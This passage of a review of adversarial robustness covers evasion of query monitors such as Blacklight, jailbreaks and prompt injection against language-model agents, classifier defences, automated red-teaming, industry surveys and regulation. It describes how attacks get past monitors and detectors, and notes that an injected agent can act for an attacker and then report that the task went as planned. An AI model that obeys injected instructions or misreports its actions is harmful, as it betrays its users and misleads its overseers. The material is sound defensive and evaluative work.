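One targeted attack's success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to 99%. It took an average of 1,540 queries, compared with about 900 on an undefended model. On ImageNet the same attack succeeded every time, while an attack that used only labels succeeded on half the images. At commercial prices, the extra queries cost from under $1 to about $18 per adversarial example. A stricter threshold raised the false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining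 Blacklight with another monitor also helped little, since one attack succeeded 95% of the time. Because the newer attacks needed far fewer queries, they could defeat the account-based system by Chen and colleagues with only 2 to 21 accounts.

Later monitors have done better against this method. *AdvQDet* (2024) reduced the attack's success rate to 0% and detected it within about three queries on average. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, found an easier way to get past Blacklight by shifting one random pixel in each stretch by a full rounding step. This changes nearly all the codes, and the attacker can estimate the rounding step and the length of the stretches with some trial and error.

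Lee and colleagues also found that Blacklight flags harmless stills from a fixed camera because they look alike. Their own monitor adds a second check. During an attack, the probability of the original label tends to follow a trend from one query to the next, because each query builds on earlier answers, whereas with camera stills it should vary without a trend. In a test on sequences of 50 queries, the second check removed all the false alarms.

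In a separate test on mixed traffic, they report an average false-positive rate of 6% on ImageNet, compared with 42% for Blacklight. They define this rate once as the share of harmless queries flagged and once as the share of alarms that were false, so it is unclear how many legitimate users would be affected. Their monitor took an average of about 45 queries to identify an attack on ImageNet. Square Attack fooled a ResNet-50 in an average of 73 queries, so some attacks may succeed before the monitor detects them.

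No query monitor can detect a pure transfer attack, the main kind used against commercial vision-language models.

### Judging a defence as part of a system

A fully informed attacker can defeat nearly all these defences, but *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that this is the wrong test for a deployed system. A login system does not have to make passwords impossible to guess, because it can lock an account after a few failed attempts. Similarly, the operator of a query monitor can limit queries, block accounts or investigate.

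The paper's main example is a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows how the detection model works and can see at least 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 entries in a week. A member of staff with that much access would be a security problem with or without machine learning. Real attackers also tend to use cruder methods. A study of phishing pages that got past a working detector found blurring, cropping and misspelling, but none of the attacks from the research literature.

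The paper also tests monitoring directly. Blacklight, with a memory of 50 queries, caught 93 of 100 PGD attacks on an adversarially trained network. When the attacker sent 35 rounds of harmless queries between attack rounds, it still caught 75. With longer gaps, almost every attack succeeded. The attacker therefore has to send extra queries and guess how long the memory is, risking detection if she guesses too low and wasting queries if she guesses too high.

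This experiment gives the defender an unusual advantage, because someone who can run PGD normally has a copy of the model and can compute the attack without sending any suspicious queries. The paper acknowledges that the model itself must be robust if the attacker already has an adversarial example, and that an attacker could train a surrogate using harmless queries.

The usual objection is that developers tend to present making attacks harder as if it were robustness. A reviewer quoted in the paper rejected one defence for this reason, saying it gave the network no "real robustness". Talluri describes a recurring pattern in which optimistic claims fail under stronger attacks or correct gradients. Blacklight fits this pattern, since the reported attack success rate against it rose from 0% to 99% once the attacker adapted.

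The reply is a strong objection to such claims, but the defences may still be useful. Their value depends on how much harder they make an adaptive attack, relative to what the attacker stands to gain. An extra $18 will not deter someone who can gain thousands of dollars by evading a fraud check, but a few hundred rejected queries might if each one can lead to a blocked account or an investigation. The developer should therefore report the added queries, money and risk of discovery under an adaptive attack, separately from the model's robust accuracy.

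## The same cycle for language models and agents

A language model takes in text, and often images, and writes a reply. An agent is a language model with tools, so it can also read e-mails, click on web pages, run code or move money. Developers run the same cycle of attack, assessment and defence on both. But no agreed norm limits what an attacker may write. An open-ended reply also usually has no single correct label, so assessors look for harm instead of misclassification.

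### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the model reads while working for the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize an e-mail that contains instructions to forward private files.

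Both fit the definition of an adversarial example with two substitutions. Let u be the user's task and c the outside content. The attacker replaces c with c′ and succeeds if

harm(agent(u, c′)) = 1, with c′ in S

The set S of contents that the attacker could supply, such as any e-mail or any advertisement on a page, replaces the budget ε, and the harm function replaces the test f(x′) ≠ y. For a jailbreak, the attacker changes u instead. Counting altered words would be a poor substitute for a norm, because an e-mail's writer chooses every word. A pixel budget still makes sense for some images, as in the transfer attacks on commercial models, but a pop-up on a web page only has to look ordinary.

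The harm function has to cover an agent's actions as well as its words. Users tend to see only the final reply, so an agent can carry out an attacker's instruction and then report that the task went as planned.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to a weakness that databases once had. Attackers could type commands into a form field, and the software would run them. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text. But natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, and developers train models to follow instructions. Developers mark which text comes from the user and which from the system, but research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, as summarised by the software developer Simon Willison, found that models cannot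 reliably tell the two apart.

### Training the model against attacks

For language models, human testers or other AI models generate the attacks. The developer measures how often these succeed and how often the model refuses harmless requests, then trains the model or a separate classifier on the successful attacks.

Adversarial training of an image classifier computes a new attack for every batch. Doing this with text takes a lot of compute, because an attacker can replace one word with another but can't move a small fraction of the way towards it. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known gradient attack, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to optimise about 20 tokens (words or parts of words). That is 256,000 queries for one example, compared with ten gradient steps for an image.

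Inside the model, however, every token becomes a vector, and vectors can change by small amounts. A designer can therefore attack these internal representations instead of the text:

min over θ of E[ max L_safe(h + δ) ] + β · E[ L_useful ], where the maximum is over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Here h stands for the vectors that a harmful request produces at some layer, L_safe is the loss on a safe reply, and L_useful is the ordinary loss on harmless requests. PGD can approximate the inner maximum in a few steps. Without the second term, a model that refused everything would solve the problem perfectly, so β controls how much usefulness the designer gives up for safety. Unlike image training, this method includes some changes δ that correspond to no input anyone could type, so the model may lose usefulness by learning to resist attacks that cannot occur. A real sentence may also move the vectors further than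 ε.

Many published defences train on attacks prepared in advance, which takes less computation than optimising new ones during training. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested three defences of this kind. Meta SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, had allowed 2% of a fixed set of attacks but allowed 96% of adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded in every case tested against both StruQ, another defence against injection, and Circuit Breakers, which trains a model so that its internal representations break down when it starts to produce harmful text. Nasr and colleagues conclude, as researchers did for image classifiers, that only training with attacks optimised inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness.

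In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) measured how much usefulness a model can lose when it is retrained. They started with a version of Google's open model Gemma 4 12B whose refusals had already been removed. An AI agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, then spent 12 hours writing training examples, retraining the model and testing each new version. The table gives results on questions the agent had not used for development.

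| Version of Gemma | Harmful help | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Official release | 26 of 663 (3.9%) | 8 of 348 (2.3%) |
| Refusals removed | 470 of 663 (70.9%) | 0 of 348 |
| Retrained by the agent | 1 of 663 (0.2%) | 25 of 348 (7.2%) |

The retrained model gave less harmful help than the official release but refused three times as many harmless requests. Skye and Eam had limited the increase in such refusals to five percentage points. The chosen version stayed within that limit during development but exceeded it on the new questions. The test shows that an agent can restore refusals quickly. It used standard sets of questions rather than attacks adapted to the retrained model, so it doesn't show that the refusals would survive a determined attacker.

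### Separate input and output classifiers

A developer can instead leave the model's weights unchanged and add separate classifiers. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the reply and can stop it. Retraining a classifier is much quicker than retraining the main model, and a bad update affects only the requests it wrongly blocks.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes plain-language rules about what is allowed. The rules permit help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic generates artificial conversations from these rules and trains the classifiers on them. It reports that the first generation of classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

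Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version increased refusals by only 0.38% but needed 23% more computation, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites as one reason the system was hard to deploy. The newer paper reports another round of the cycle, in which researchers attacked the old classifiers, found two classes of attack that evaded them, and built a replacement that was more robust, needed less computation and refused fewer harmless requests.

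Anthropic also gave the US and UK government institutes that test AI models access to several successive versions of the classifiers. The institutes found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the next version.

A classifier can also monitor conversations after the model replies. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after every response. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few words of output. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't account for misuse that both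 missed. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, as in the earlier detector example, only about one in 129 flagged conversations would be harmful. Each assessment therefore includes a priority score so that reviewers can start with the worst cases.

### The re-test of twelve defences

As with image detectors, an attacker can try to fool the classifier and the main model together. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences, including four such classifiers, using automated attacks and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences.

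| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks part of the text so the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

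Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences. PIGuard did best in the table but still stopped fewer than a third of the attacks. The detectors also had more false alarms than the other defences, and making them strict enough to catch the successful attacks would have caused many more.

For image classifiers, a simple algorithm such as PGD finds attacks far more reliably than a person could. Nasr and colleagues found the opposite for language models. On a selected set of tests, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans, because only one of several hundred people had to succeed, but it shows that a developer could not rely on the automated attacks of 2025 alone.

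### Anthropic's automated attacker

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a method for finding jailbreaks that would match the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, after comparing the new system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September.

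The company described the system, called Anvil, in November. It runs many separate Claude sessions that attack a protected model and adjust their requests based on the responses. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives the main results. In one biological-weapons bounty, human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions. Anvil needed one to two days to find jailbreaks that gave significant harmful information. Across eight questions and three versions of the classifiers, it found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers in 23 of 24 combinations and an equally severe one in the other.

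Human testers still found a wider range of attacks than Anvil. Anthropic sorted a sample of the attempts into 54 strategies, of which 30 were used by both, 18 only by the human testers, and 6 only by Anvil. Testing with Anvil alone would have missed a third of the strategies, though those 18 generally scored lower than the 6 that only Anvil found.

Anthropic also used Anvil to improve classifiers that stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. The table compares earlier and later versions.

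| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed, Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed, Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate of extraction in real traffic, Claude Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success rate of extraction in real traffic, Claude Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The second and third rows count the requests Anvil sent before half its test sessions had extracted a substantial amount of reasoning. An attacker who could adapt needed only three to three and a half times as many requests to succeed against the improved classifier, whereas replaying the stored attacks would have suggested that the classifier had become almost 80 times better. The results from real traffic are encouraging, but Anthropic made other improvements in the same period and does not credit Anvil with the whole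 decline.

Safeguards had a similar effect when the protected model had to carry out cyberattacks in a simulated environment. Anvil needed up to 28 times as many messages, but it still completed most of the tasks.

Anvil's speed isn't a direct estimate of what an outsider could do, because Anvil can probe the classifiers' scores, which attackers normally can't see. It also depends on an attacking model without safeguards. When Anthropic turned on safeguards for the attacking Claude, they blocked 97% of the sessions. An outsider would need another capable model, and Anvil generally succeeded more often with stronger models.

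### Web agents and the cost of retraining a detector

In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defences for agents that use websites. They built 360 pages based on ten real sites, each with a deceptive pop-up whose harmful destination does not appear on the screen. They measured success at three levels:

- **Diversion:** the agent reaches the attacker's page.
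- **Engagement:** the agent interacts with that page.
- **Compromise:** the agent completes the harmful action, such as entering login details or downloading a file.

Half the pages tested a browser-use agent, which receives a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields. The other half tested a computer-use agent, which sees only the screenshot. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and could test up to ten versions of a page. The table gives compromise rates for selected defences, along with the averages over all 11 browser-use defences and all 10 computer-use defences.

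| Defence | Browser use, fixed attack | Browser use, adaptive attack | Computer use, fixed attack | Computer use, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not tested | 92.0% | not tested |
| WARD-2B (detector) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard (screenshot detector) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the task) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
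| ICD (examples of cautious behaviour) | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average of all defences | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

Adaptation made a large difference only for the few defences that had worked against the fixed pages. The others hardly helped even before the attacker adapted, although several defences had stopped nearly all the openly malicious pop-ups in an older benchmark. DeAction gave partial protection but raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser-use agent.

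Zhang and colleagues then took the next step of the cycle by retraining WARD-2B on their attack pages. The compromise rate fell to 0% for both agents. But when they replaced the pop-ups with legitimate notices, the detector's false-alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for browser use and 38.9% for computer use. It had apparently learned to recognise pop-ups rather than deception. The compromise rates before retraining come from the fixed attack, so the 0% seems to measure resistance to the kind of page the detector had just trained on. A new round of adaptive attacks would be a better test.

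Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and the leading commercial agents may do much better. Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques had a 1% success rate against its browser agent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk. The 92% and 1% rates come from different attacks on different pages, so the gap cannot be attributed to the agents alone.

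### Restricting what an agent may do

Some defences work outside the model to limit the damage when it follows a malicious instruction. Progent, for example, checks every action against fixed rules. If a user has asked only for a summary of an e-mail, the rules can forbid sending anything, whatever instructions the e-mail contains. The attacker then has to cause harm through permitted actions, which is a different problem from fooling a classifier.

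Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested most such systems only against fixed attacks, the same method that made the twelve defences look strong. They tested Progent with a small open model, where it reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks, because they tried only one hand-written type.

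The restrictions can also stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. With CaMeL, another such system, an agent completed 77% of its tasks under attack, compared with 84% without the defence. CaMeL allowed no successful injections within its threat model, but most of these systems are better at blocking harmful actions than at preventing leaks of private information.

OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and developers now combine several defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists training the model to behave safely, isolating it in test environments, blocking dangerous requests and monitoring its use.

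### Why the results are hard to compare

Two image classifiers tested with AutoAttack at 8/255 have faced the same test. Language models have no such common test, and the number of attempts can change the result greatly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Some situations must therefore be much harder to attack than others, and a buyer can't tell from a single-attempt rate how many of them are safe.

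The same problem affects public competitions. In a 2025 competition run by the security company Gray Swan, participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 made an agent break its rules. The success rate of about 3% depends on how many poor attacks people sent as well as on how robust the agents were.

Developers also report security results differently. VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave success rates for four kinds of agent use, while OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores without separating the kinds of use or showing the effect of repeated attempts. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tried to provide a common measure by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. In July 2026, the estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude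 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Cost is easier to interpret than a success rate, but the estimate depends on the tester's skill and can fall when someone finds a better attack.

Deciding what counts as harm introduces further differences. Many studies use an AI model to judge the replies. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks can fool the judge too, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. A jailbreak may also yield anything from textbook facts to a working plan. Anthropic has proposed a draft severity scale, but the field has not agreed on one.

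Experts can disagree about which attacks in the same test succeeded. In Anthropic's cyberattack tests, outside specialists tried 22 combinations of task and protected model and reported success in 11. Anthropic rejected 9 of the 11 because the specialists had used a less protected model for part of the work, while its definition of success required the protected model to carry out every step. That definition is sensible for testing one model's safeguards, but a real attacker could use both models.

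## How organisations assess a model and decide on release

The large AI developers attack their own language models before release and publish some of the results. Most organisations that use machine learning build less conspicuous systems, such as fraud checks or malware filters. Surveys suggest that few of these organisations run the full cycle of attack, assessment and defence, although the largest surveys date from 2023 or earlier.

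### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) at Microsoft interviewed the people responsible for machine learning and for security at 28 organisations. All 28 considered the security of their AI important, but 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem, all of them large companies or government bodies. When asked which attack would affect them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples.

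Popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch minimise whatever loss the developer chooses, and ordinary training leaves a model with almost no accuracy under attack. Many security analysts nevertheless expected models built with these libraries to be secure already. The organisations sampled included no start-ups and were weighted towards finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, so other organisations may have been even less prepared.

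For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups. Many did not distinguish attacks on a model from ordinary computer break-ins. One, asked about evasion, said the attacker would need to know "which keys we use". Seven doubted anyone would have the motive or the ability to attack their model, and four thought someone else was responsible for the problem, such as the client or another team. Eight mentioned measures that could make such attacks harder, but they had often adopted them for other reasons. For example, some retrained their models to improve accuracy.

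For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. Twenty-four said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five of them described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of those five described evasion. Two of the three evasion cases concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

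The same survey found that organisations had more safeguards if they had already experienced a circumvention, thought an attack likely, or had used machine learning for longer. The link with past incidents fits the reactive arms race better than the proactive one. The safeguards also included documentation and incident plans, so an organisation could have many of them without having tested its model.

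In a larger survey for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders can access. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box evasion attack. The share rises to 34.6% for evasion attacks that do not need the model's parameters. The table compares the number of queries outsiders could send with the number that published black-box attacks need.

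| Queries allowed | Share of practitioners | Attack papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

An attack that needs 1,000 queries could run against 24.1% of these systems. Reducing the requirement to 100 queries raises that share by only 4.8 percentage points, because most companies allow either very few queries or as many as the attacker likes. Even a limit just under 100 may not prevent an attack, since Square Attack sometimes needs fewer queries than that.

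Nearly half the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models made by others. If the original model is public, an attacker who identifies it probably has a good surrogate for a transfer attack, however strictly queries to the fine-tuned model are limited.

More recent evidence is limited. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning, though the sample is too small to establish that difference. Concern may also have little effect on what companies do, because in the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, knowledge of AI security had no influence on how much access a company gave outsiders.

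None of these surveys followed a model through a release decision. Talluri reviewed nine leading works on robustness testing and noted that there were no field studies of attacks in production and no research on how practitioners interpret robustness reports.

### What recorded incidents show about attackers

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that practitioners have given defences against adversarial examples low priority because real attackers use simpler methods. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

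They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 web pages, which then went to human experts. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques known for decades.

That sample, however, contains only pages close to the detector's decision boundary. It would not include a page that an attacker had optimised until the detector classified it as harmless with high confidence.

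Another reason to consider simple attackers is the money and effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winner last, so the number of queries doesn't reflect the time people spent. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included human effort.

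An attacker may also face defences besides the model, as in Facebook's spam detection. Its first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is used mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system combines the results of several layers and does not respond instantly, so a spammer gets little feedback on any one attempt.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is run by the American non-profit MITRE. It includes a fraud in which two people in China bought photographs of faces, turned them into videos and fed these to a tax office's facial-recognition check through a modified phone. They used the access to issue false invoices worth about $77 million. In another case study, researchers got malware past an AI detector made by the company Cylance by adding the same string to each file.

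The second case was a demonstration, so not every case study in ATLAS records a crime. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three grades for the techniques in the catalogue. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The "realized" grade is the relevant one for an analyst who wants to know what criminals do.

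The catalogue is also small, with 33 case studies in September 2025 and, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, 42 that November. Contributions are voluntary, and victims have reasons to stay silent. Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, likewise found little public knowledge of which attacks occur in practice. A successful evasion may not raise an alarm, and the altered file or image rarely reveals how the attacker found the change.

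Later papers often repeat the conclusion without new evidence. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real gradient attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues were more cautious, and answered their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

A model may need protection even if no criminal computes gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones. The records also mostly predate capable coding agents, which can now write an attack for a few dollars. If criminals choose the cheapest method that works, they could switch to sophisticated attacks as these become cheaper.

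### What standards and laws ask for

An organisation without its own procedure can follow published standards, most of which are voluntary. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties, but only for certain systems and models.

| Document | Status | What it asks for or provides |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Voluntary guidance | Common terms for attacks and mitigations, with their known limits |
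| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Voluntary standard | Ways to assess the robustness of neural networks; part 1 gives an overview and part 2 covers formal proofs |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Basic security for AI systems, including security tests before release |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Legal duty, postponed | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Legal duty, in force | Documented adversarial testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk |

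A voluntary standard can still bind a company if a customer writes it into a contract.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use adversarial examples. High-risk systems include software that assesses a person's creditworthiness, but the Act exempts software that detects financial fraud from that entry. A bank could therefore have an Article 15 duty for its credit model but none for its fraud filter, even though criminals attack the filter every day.

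These duties were due to start in August 2026 for many systems. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025. It covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must test the model adversarially, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

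None of the five documents sets a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. This is reasonable, since no single figure would suit both a road-sign classifier and a chatbot, but two companies can follow the same document and run very different tests. Tekeste and colleagues treat regulation and standards as governance, which makes organisations check robustness but gives no technical assurance of it. Under the Act, most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance, so a weak test may go unnoticed until the system fails.

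### What toolkits automate

Software can run much of the assessment. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM created, contains ready-made attacks and defences. The analyst wraps the model in a standard interface, specifies the valid input range, then chooses an attack and sets its perturbation budget, step size and number of steps. ART produces altered inputs, and the analyst measures the model's accuracy on them.

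Other tools specialise. Microsoft's Counterfit supports security assessments of machine-learning models, garak scans language models for about 100 kinds of weakness, and PyRIT automates attacks that take several turns of conversation. Talluri's AUTO-ART combines more than 50 attacks with 28 defences. It can run each time a developer changes the code, as Kumar and colleagues called for in 2020. It also links its results to parts of the AI Act and to voluntary frameworks. These links help an auditor find the relevant test, but they do not show that the test was adequate.

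The analyst still has to check that the tool's settings match the model. Suppose a model takes pixel values from 0 to 255, and the analyst enters the usual budget of 8/255, which assumes values from 0 to 1. The attacker can then change each pixel by only about 0.03 colour steps instead of 8, and almost any model will pass. The software reports no error, because 0.03 is a valid budget.

A toolkit's default settings also matter, as ART's version of Auto-PGD showed in AttackBench. Toolkits cannot determine whether a real applicant could submit a given altered loan application, and a standard set of attacks is not adapted to an unusual defence. If a tool reports 60% robust accuracy, the organisation must still decide whether that is good enough for release.

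### A worked release decision

Suppose a company has to choose between two image classifiers. The ordinary one is 99.5% accurate on unaltered inputs and, by assumption, always wrong under attack. The robust one is 93.6% accurate on unaltered inputs and 75.28% accurate under attack. *VanillaBench* gives these three percentages for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model and the top-ranked robust one.

Let q be the share of inputs that attackers have altered. The error rates are

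ordinary model: 0.5% × (1 − q) + 100% × q

robust model: 6.4% × (1 − q) + 24.72% × q

If 1% of 10,000 inputs are attacked, the ordinary model makes about 150 errors and the robust one about 658. If 10% are attacked, the ordinary model makes 1,045 errors and the robust one 823.

The robust model makes 5.9 percentage points more errors on unaltered inputs and 75.28 points fewer on attacked ones. The two models make equally many errors when

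q = 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28) = 7.3%

Few services have attackers behind 7.3% of their inputs, so a company that only counted errors would usually release the ordinary model. But errors rarely cost the same. One engineer told Kumar and colleagues that he needed to know the worst possible outcome if someone fooled the system. If an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as one on an ordinary input, the threshold becomes

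q = 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28k)

| Cost of an error under attack, relative to an ordinary error | Robust model is cheaper above this share of attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.9% |
| 1 | 7.3% |
| 10 | 0.78% |
| 100 | 0.078% |
| 1,000 | 0.0078% |

If an ordinary error costs $1 in staff time and a successful fraud costs $1,000, the robust model is worth using once about one input in 12,800 comes from an attacker. *VanillaBench* compares the lost accuracy to an insurance premium. The comparison fits because the company accepts lower accuracy all the time but benefits only when someone attacks.

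The company also needs an estimate of q. If specialists examine 10,000 randomly chosen inputs and find no attack, q is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. That is low enough to justify choosing the ordinary model if k is 100. If k is 1,000, the specialists would have to examine about 38,000 inputs without finding an attack to justify the same choice. The estimate assumes that they recognise every attack they see.

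Small errors in the robustness test have little effect on the result. An adapted attack lowered this robust model's accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, which raises the first threshold only from 7.3% to 7.5%. The type of attack matters far more. Real attackers might use crude changes that fool the ordinary model 30% of the time and the robust one 20%. The robust model's benefit on attacked inputs would then shrink from 75.28 percentage points to 10, and the threshold would rise to 37% if all errors count equally. The company should therefore use accuracy under the attacks it expects, and treat the white-box result as a warning of how much damage stronger attacks could do.

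Past traffic may also be a poor guide to q, because more people will attack a model once word spreads that it is easy to fool. A company that releases the ordinary model because attacks are rare should decide beforehand what value of q would make it reconsider.

The company usually has options besides choosing between two models. It could keep the ordinary classifier and have a person review large payments, or limit what an account can do in a day. Such measures reduce the company's loss from a successful attack, and hence k, without lowering accuracy on other users' inputs.

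### What to retest after release

A robustness result applies to one version of a model, used in one way. The table lists changes that make it out of date.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Retraining, fine-tuning or compressing the model | Clean accuracy, and robust accuracy under attacks computed on the new version |
| A new input filter or a different way of resizing images | The whole system, with an attack adapted to the new step |
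| More detailed outputs or a higher query limit | Black-box attacks that use the new access |
| A leak or publication of the model's parameters | White-box attacks, if earlier tests relied on secrecy |
| A stronger published attack, or a corrected fault in the testing software | The existing model, even though it has not changed |
| New kinds of users or inputs | Clean and robust accuracy on recent data |

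Under ETSI's standard, developers are to treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system after a substantial modification, and requires the provider to monitor the system in use. Neither rule helps much when the model stays the same but attacks improve (the fifth row of the table). A company can deal with this by scheduling tests in advance. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has begun publishing rapid reports on major incidents, so the security team can regularly check for new techniques.

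Brink and colleagues recommend repeating adversarial training periodically with newly discovered examples. The team should keep some of those examples out of training for testing, and should also compute new attacks on the retrained model.

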